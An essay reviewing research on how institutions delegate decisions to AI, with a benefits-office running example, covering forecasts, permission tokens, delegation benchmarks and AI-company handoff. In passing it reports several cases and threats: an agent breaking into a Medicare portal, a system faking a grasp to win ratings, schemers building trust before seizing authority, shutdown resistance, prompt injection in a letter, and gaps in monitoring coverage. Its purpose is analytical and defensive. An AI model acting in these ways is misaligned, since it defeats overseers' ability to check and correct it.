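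Researchers can also observe some of these harms directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people actually use language models. It sensibly doesn't treat accepting advice as a problem in itself, since people have always deferred to doctors and accountants. It also proposes a link to gradual disempowerment. Before people have to compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Those using AI could win by working faster, even if their work fits human values less well, and a growing share of important work would then be of that kind. Conversation records can show how individuals use AI, but researchers would need to study institutions to find out whether this competition is happening.

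Researchers also study near-term delegation because it is uncertain when much more capable AI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated when AI would outperform most top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert estimate was 2050 and the median superforecaster estimate was 2047. Governments could delegate a great deal to AI in the two decades before then.

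The same forecasters expected faster progress on software. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. By December 2026, AI agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate may have been below 80 per cent, but 2030 already looks too late. The experts' forecasts for other occupations could also be too late, and anyone planning research should allow for both a much shorter and a much longer wait than the medians suggest.

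Studying delegation has some value whether AI progress is slow or fast. If it is slow, officials will spend decades working alongside imperfect software. If it is fast, AI companies will soon have to decide how much of their own research to hand over to AI systems.

### What a survey of experts adds

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

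The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by September 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Assuming organisations took no new precautions, the average estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. Assuming they took practical, affordable precautions, it stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24.

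The details support both sides of the argument about priorities. The experts estimated that, without new precautions, AI with dangerous capabilities had a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the concentration of power in a few hands an 18 per cent chance. Overreliance and unsafe use, probably the category closest to careless delegation, ranked only 20th for severity but eighth when the experts each chose the three risks that most concerned them. This difference may be partly because only people with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity, while everyone chose a top three.

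These percentages probably overstate the danger. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, although for far larger catastrophes. AI could also meet the financial threshold by causing $100 billion in losses without threatening human control of anything.

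For gradual disempowerment, though, the survey could err in the other direction. A loss of influence that takes 30 years would barely show up in a forecast of its first five years, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have found a cyberattack easier to picture than slow social change. The survey is good evidence that experts worry about many risks at once, but a poor guide to which risk deserves the next research grant, because it didn't cover how much any particular remedy would achieve.

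### Institutions as a brake on AI

People disagree about more than whether AI will transform the world. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) classifies views by how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI system and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, while people who mainly want to protect existing professions and procedures take only the obstacles seriously.

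Kapoor and colleagues take both near-term delegation and superintelligence seriously. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change more slowly because people and organisations take time to adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They also want society to become better at withstanding AI's harms, instead of relying mainly on making the models safe.

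Their essay announces a new research organisation, so it is partly a case for funding their own approach. It develops a position that two of them set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also published by the institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly doubt that even artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, would let a bureaucracy run without people.

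If these writers are right, researchers should study institutions most, because institutions determine how AI affects people. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that competition removes such obstacles over time. Managers under the Emirati plan face pressure to adopt AI agents quickly, yet the government had launched only a few by late 2026, roughly as Kapoor and colleagues would predict. The plan's results in 2028 will be better evidence on this question than these arguments.

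### The case for putting superintelligence first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, put superintelligence first in its 2025 report on AI governance. The main reason is that extinction can't be corrected. Australia could refund Robodebt's victims, and a company can stop using an AI shopkeeper, but if a superintelligent system killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from the mistake. Research money and talented people are also limited, so if such a system may arrive within a few years, a decade spent improving benefits offices could be wasted.

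Most remedies for careless delegation would also fail against a superintelligent system that had escaped human control. A tribunal can overturn a debt because the department obeys its rulings, but such a system would have no reason to obey anyone. This argument is sound if superintelligence is near and likely to have the wrong goals. People who doubt either condition can accept the logic and still choose different priorities.

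Ryan Greenblatt shares much of this concern but expresses it in terms of delegation. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he argues that it will become impractical to avoid deferring to AI systems on more and more decisions. He sees the decisive step as an AI company letting these systems do virtually all the work of making their successors safe, managing outside threats and choosing the company's strategy. Every later decision would depend on how well the systems did this work.

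Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are more likely to be scheming and harder to supervise. Systems about as capable as the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast as those experts. He would have AI companies begin with partial deference, in which people keep the tasks that the systems can't yet do reliably, such as strategy. People would keep control of long-term questions about values, including how to govern the world.

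Greenblatt hopes that if the first AI systems were sufficiently honest, wise and competent, they would make their successors more so, and mistakes would shrink from one generation to the next. He puts the chance of success after such a start at perhaps more than 90 per cent, even if the systems have only a month's lead over outside threats. This is one researcher's guess, with a question mark in the original, and it does not account for how likely such a start is. Greenblatt admits that it is unclear how the process would work and how hard it would be to reach that starting point. He regards deferring to AI in a hurry as hugely risky and would much prefer to buy more time.

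Greenblatt also disagrees with the AI Futures Project's draft about when to hand over trust. The draft's rule of thumb is to trust only AI systems that are trustworthy. In a comment on the draft, Greenblatt says it may be right to give up control even when there is a serious chance that the systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. The draft's author, who had allowed for the same exception himself, replied that people shouldn't start treating such a handover as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

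In Greenblatt's view, superintelligence and near-term delegation partly overlap as subjects, because an AI company is an institution whose researchers could end up like the officer with 200 files, approving plans they had no time to check. Studies of how incentives, caseloads and shortlists affect human reviewers could therefore help with the delegation he considers most important.

They would help only up to a point, because the work he wants AI systems to take over is extremely hard to check. A benefits office can test its officers with planted errors because somebody knows what each claimant earned. Nobody yet knows the correct plan for making a more capable AI system safe, so an AI company can't test its reviewers this way.

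## How near-term delegation changes research agendas

Much technical safety research has been about getting one AI system to do what one person wants. When an institution delegates a decision, further questions arise, such as who gives the instructions, which other AI systems take part, and whether people could take the decision back. Researchers began to organise their work around these questions before AI agents were common.

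### One person or many, one AI system or many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out 29 directions for research on preventing AI from causing human extinction. They describe what happens between people and AI systems as delegation, and they sort the directions by how many of each take part. The examples in this table apply their four cases to the benefits office:

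| People | AI systems | Research directions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 12 | An officer asks an AI system to work out one overpayment. |
| One | Several | 8 | She supervises separate AI agents that match wages, write notices and answer letters. |
| Several | One | 5 | The department, the treasury and a claimants' charity all want a say in how one system works. |
| Several | Several | 4 | The department's AI agents negotiate with AI agents that work for claimants. |

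In each case, Critch and Krueger want people to keep three abilities. Comprehension means understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction means being able to tell it what to do. Control means being able to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down. An officer comprehends the benefits software if she can predict that it will wrongly treat three weeks' pay as a fortnight's. She instructs it by telling it to divide the pay by date, and she controls it if she can stop the notice when the software doesn't follow her instruction.

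The multiplicity thesis, from the 2020 paper "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", is that one-to-one delegation (one person, one AI system) will likely turn into many-to-many delegation soon after it works well. More people will become involved because outsiders will want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The number of systems will also grow, because the creators can make money by selling copies and rivals will try to build something similar. The thesis has held up well since 2020, as several companies now sell models of similar ability and institutions run many copies of each.

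Researchers may not have to solve the many-to-many case in advance, because people might coordinate by ordinary political means. Governments did this when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But people might also be too slow. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, competing firms' trading programs interacted in ways that nobody had planned. Critch and Krueger don't predict which will happen, but argue that it is wise to work on the technical problems before anyone urgently needs the answers. In simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, separate AI agents often did worse than a shared one, which suggests that some of these problems already exist.

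The "one person" in this scheme can be a whole institution if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell whether an institution qualifies, which is a large gap for anyone who wants to delegate an institution's decisions. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers advised that income averaging might be unlawful, while ministers counted on the savings. Software that served the government would have had to side with either the lawyers or the ministers, and would probably have obeyed whoever wrote its instructions.

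To test whether several people with a legitimate say can be treated as one principal, an institution could have them decide the same sample of cases separately. If they mostly agree about which debts to pursue, treating them as one principal does little harm. Otherwise, they should resolve the disagreement themselves before it is resolved by default in the software.

### AI systems without goals of their own

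Supervised delegation is a proposed middle course between tools and full autonomy. A tool does a fixed job through an interface its designer planned. A fully autonomous system pursues its own goals for long periods, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Under supervised delegation, an AI system would make decisions flexibly and act on them, but only within the tasks people gave it, and it would have no goals outside those tasks.

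If an officer asked such a system to check the claimant's earnings in March, it would not correct an underpayment it noticed in April. Supporters of the idea accept this drawback because a clear boundary is easier to train for and may stop developers from sliding into full autonomy before they understand the risks. The boundary would have ruled out the Medicare breach, because no reasonable reading of a request to research medical spending includes breaking into a government portal.

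Users would provide most of the supervision by rating the system's conduct, and developers would train later versions on those ratings. Users would give lower ratings for actions that went beyond the task, even helpful ones. But people can misjudge what they see. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI system for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. More capable systems could earn good ratings in misleading ways that are much harder to notice.

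### Which tasks to hand over

A department also needs to decide which tasks to delegate in the first place. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, list 11 features of a task that should affect this choice. Two parts of the overpayment case score very differently on them:

| Feature | Calculating the overpayment | Deciding whether to waive it |
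|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A few steps | Hardship, fault and cost all matter |
| Criticality | An error creates a false debt | A refusal could cost her the flat |
| Uncertainty | Which dates the payslip covers | What she will earn next month |
| Duration | Minutes | Days, if she must send documents |
| Cost | Very little computing | More, to read letters and ask questions |
| Resources needed | Payroll and benefit records | Also her letters, and perhaps an interview |
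| Constraints | The benefit formula | The legal grounds for a waiver |
| Verifiability | High, since anyone can redo the sum | Low, since careful officers may disagree |
| Reversibility | High until the notice goes out | Low once she has lost the flat |
| Contextuality | Little background needed | Medical and family details |
| Subjectivity | Low | High |

Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can check the result. If a task is too hard to check, they say the delegator should divide it into smaller pieces until each one can be tested precisely. This works well for the calculation, which divides into reading the dates, assigning wages to the fortnight and applying the formula. It works badly for the waiver, because an office can verify that the hospital letter is genuine and that the rent is overdue, but must still decide whether she deserves relief. Dividing the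 task could even be misleading, because the verified facts may make the remaining judgement look verified too.

If a task failed, the system could automatically reassign it when its effects were easy to undo, but would have to stop or call a person when they were serious and permanent. How easily an institution can undo a decision depends partly on how quickly it notices the mistake. A department can withdraw a false notice the next morning with little harm done, but Michigan refunded people years later, after some had gone bankrupt. Before a department classes a type of decision as reversible, it should find out how long its errors usually last.

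Tomašev and colleagues also suggest ways to protect people's skills, such as giving staff some cases that software could handle and sending junior staff cases slightly harder than those they have mastered. They would ask reviewers for written reasons mainly when a case is uncertain or important, since constant requests teach people to approve without thinking. These ideas address problems that Green and others had described, but the paper includes no experiments testing whether they work.

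### Whether AI agents know when to ask

Other researchers have tested whether AI models take reversibility into account. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that were supposed to differ in one respect. In one pair, the user asks to have generated files cleaned up, and the proposed action either moves a picture to the trash or deletes it permanently.

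Models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action was irreversible, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The size of the irreversibility effect is uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs about reversibility or the stakes also differed in some other way.

The most useful finding for an institution is that models asked less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. An office that questions a model about its judgement before buying it could therefore be badly misled. However, three of the models followed explicit rules almost perfectly when Pochampally provided them. A department should write down which actions need approval, then test the AI agent in a working copy of its own systems.

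Three computer science students supplied the human answers for comparison, and they often disagreed with one another. They were also more lenient than the models about actions nobody had requested. Their answers are weak evidence of what a claimant would want an AI agent to ask about, but the gap between judging and acting doesn't depend on them.

### Permissions that narrow

An AI agent that can identify when to consult a person may still fail to do so, or may follow a fraudster's instructions. Engineers are therefore building limits that don't rely on the model's judgement.

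Suppose the benefits office lets an AI agent read claimants' records and propose repayment plans. The agent asks a second one to compare a payslip with what the claimant reported. If the first agent shares its login, the second can read every claimant's file. With a narrowing permission, the first agent instead passes on a digital token that allows less than its own. The second agent can use it only to read this claimant's records for March, and only for the next ten minutes. It can add restrictions before passing the token to a third agent, but it can't remove any.

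Tomašev and colleagues sketch tokens of this kind, and *AIP* (2026) presents a working version. It rejected all 600 attacks in its designers' tests and added less than 0.1 per cent to the response time of a group of AI agents. *AGENTCAP* (2026) adds a way to withdraw authority. Its software checks every link in the chain each time instead of relying on earlier approvals, so cancelling the first agent's permission also disables every permission that came from it. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for American federal agencies, requires each chain to begin with a human user, which would help an investigator trace a decision back to a person.

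Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add these rules to an organisation's existing permissions. Their software lets an AI agent open a file only if a person already has the right to open it, an unbroken chain of delegation leads from that person to the agent, and the agent is working in the right area, such as a particular project. They proved that no agent can get access without meeting all three conditions, given some assumptions about how the organisation sets up its permissions. In tests on artificial data with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, a typical check took less than seven milliseconds, and the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as without the new rules.

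Restricting an AI agent's permissions can limit the damage from an attack that deceives the model. If a claimant's letter contains hidden instructions to pay her $5,000, the agent that reads letters may be deceived by them, but it has no permission to make payments. The protection fails if the agent can get around the software that checks permissions.

Some harm also comes from combinations of permitted actions. An office might let an AI agent change a claimant's bank details and send payments, but not do both for the same person on the same day. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, Bounded Agents, that records actions and spending so it can block such combinations.

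Narrow permissions could help enforce Caputo's proposal to give AI systems authority only for specific purposes. But the tests measured speed and resistance to attack, not whether the AI agents decided well. Robodebt's software did harm without exceeding its permissions, because it was designed to calculate debts by averaging income.

### Authority that follows the evidence

Permissions can also change as an organisation learns how reliable an AI system is. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* works this out for an investment firm that has both an AI system and an older method it trusts. The firm acts on a mixture of their recommendations:

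action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × older method's recommendation

If the AI system recommends putting 80 per cent of a fund into shares, the older method recommends 40 per cent, and the weight on the AI system's recommendation, α, is 0.25, the firm puts in 50 per cent. The policy lowers α when the risk measure H(1 + D)C rises, where H is how uncertain the firm's beliefs about current conditions are, D is how unstable those beliefs are, and C is how bad the likely consequences are. The AI system's stated confidence has no direct effect on α, so the system can't gain authority just by reporting high confidence.

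The paper tested the policy in simulated markets, with these average annual returns:

| Simulated AI system | Older method alone | AI alone | Adjusted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Highly reliable | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy protected the firm from a failing AI system, but gave up much of the gain from a good one. It also had a better governance score than five simpler policies, such as a fixed α, in three of four settings. This advantage partly follows from its design, because the policy chooses α to maximise that same score. On investment performance, it only matched the average rank of a policy that follows the AI system's stated confidence.

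A benefits office couldn't copy this directly because it can't send half a notice. α would have to become something like the share of cases the software decides or the largest debt it can issue. The office might also learn of its software's errors mostly from complaints, whereas an investment firm sees its results every day.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs, which is another weakness of relying on past performance. An office could create the same problem by testing its software on simple cases and then using the results to justify giving it hard ones. Keeping a separate record for each type of case would help.

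*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a broader standard called justified delegation. Before an AI system receives more authority, it should have shown that it is competent, stays within its existing authority, leaves evidence of what it did, and can return to a safe state when something unexpected happens. The paper also recommends testing changes to the model separately from changes to the software around it, which Anthropic didn't do in Project Vend.

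### Whether people could take decisions back

An office may be able to reverse any decision its software makes and still depend on the software. Suppose a department replaced 200 officers, who each handled 200 cases a day, with software and five supervisors. If a proper check takes five minutes, the supervisors could decide only 480 of the 40,000 daily cases themselves, so they couldn't take over the work if the software were withdrawn.

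Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations measure this second kind of reversibility by assessing whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures. For example, a benefits office could switch the software off for a day in one region, then count how many cases staff decided and how many they got right. Repeating this every year would show whether the office was losing the ability to decide cases without the software.

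They also call for "agency evaluations", which would test whether an AI system reduces people's influence in any of the ways their model describes. They suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in the most important areas, such as elections and the armed forces. Such a minimum would have to count only people with real authority. Otherwise, an office could meet it by hiring more officers just to sign notices.

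*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) has a similar name but examines six ways in which AI assistants can support or undermine their users' agency. It found low to moderate support overall, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. A department might choose an assistant that scores well on all six and still lose control of its decisions, if it gives the assistant too much authority or its staff too little time.

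Managers also need to be able to return work from AI to people without embarrassment. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive tend to keep delegating more. It recommends keeping a register of what the team has delegated, why, and how well it has gone, and it treats taking work back as a routine decision. A federal manager in the Emirates, whose rating depends on adopting AI quickly, would probably find it hard to take work back whatever the register showed.

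### What AI companies have taken up

AI companies have gone further in delegating their own work to AI than in adopting most of these safeguards. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this delegation into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 90 per cent of the code the company added to its systems. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still set the overall direction and made the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

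AI systems also did most of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The oversight might still be good if the software picked out the 50 that mattered. To find out, the company would have to check records that the software hadn't flagged. If people read 3,000 of these at random and found no problems, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. But the company's figures imply 50 million to 100 million records a week, so even then the software could have missed tens of thousands of problems.

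The companies may also have less control over the biggest decisions than they appear to. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents help produce the tests of new models, and summarise and filter the results. An executive who approves a release after reading such a summary may therefore share real authority with the system that wrote it.

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to create a minimum reporting standard for review and decision-making, because companies now choose what to publish and measure it in different ways. They expect companies to remove people from this work entirely soon, and cite companies' own forecasts of 2027 or 2028. The standard would be useful even if those forecasts prove wrong.

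Researchers at technology companies have also begun studying delegation. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind and Huawei wrote two of the papers on permissions. These papers don't show how much companies or outside funders spend on delegation research compared with other safety research.

### Stronger systems and faster delegation

Methods that work on today's AI agents may fail on more capable ones, as Critch and Krueger warned about their own research directions in 2020. They noted that switching off a malfunctioning machine works well for simple machines, but it may be politically impossible once a society relies on the machine to distribute food, and a capable system might prevent its own shutdown.

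Adjusting an AI system's authority to its past performance seems especially vulnerable to scheming. A scheming system has a strong reason to behave well until it has enough authority to do what it wants, so a longer record of good conduct would bring it closer to that point without showing that it is safe. Tests may not detect scheming either, since Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

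This objection applies less to narrow permissions, which limit the damage a system can do regardless of its goals. But they still depend on software that a very capable system might break into. Near-term research therefore can't guarantee safety from superintelligence, but it can identify which safeguards depend on an AI system's honesty. Those safeguards deserve the least trust as systems improve.

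Good safeguards may also encourage institutions to delegate more. Suppose a tool halves the rate of serious errors, and an office responds by letting software decide three times as many cases. The number of serious errors the software makes would then rise by 50 per cent. Whether people are worse off depends on how often officers got the additional cases wrong, which is another reason to measure the existing error rate first.

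Faster AI work adds to the pressure to cut human review. If a project takes ten days, including one day of human review, and AI does the other nine days' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 days. Review has gone from a tenth of the time to more than half, although it still takes one day. A manager who wants to go faster will look at review next, and can cite a new monitoring tool as a respectable reason to cut it.

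Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of using its results. Learning how one person can safely delegate to one AI system helps researchers with the harder cases. Selling a method for this to thousands of institutions before anyone has studied how their systems will interact could still do harm. Once researchers publish a method, they can't decide who uses it, but they can test it under the caseloads and deadlines that institutions actually have and publish its failures along with it.
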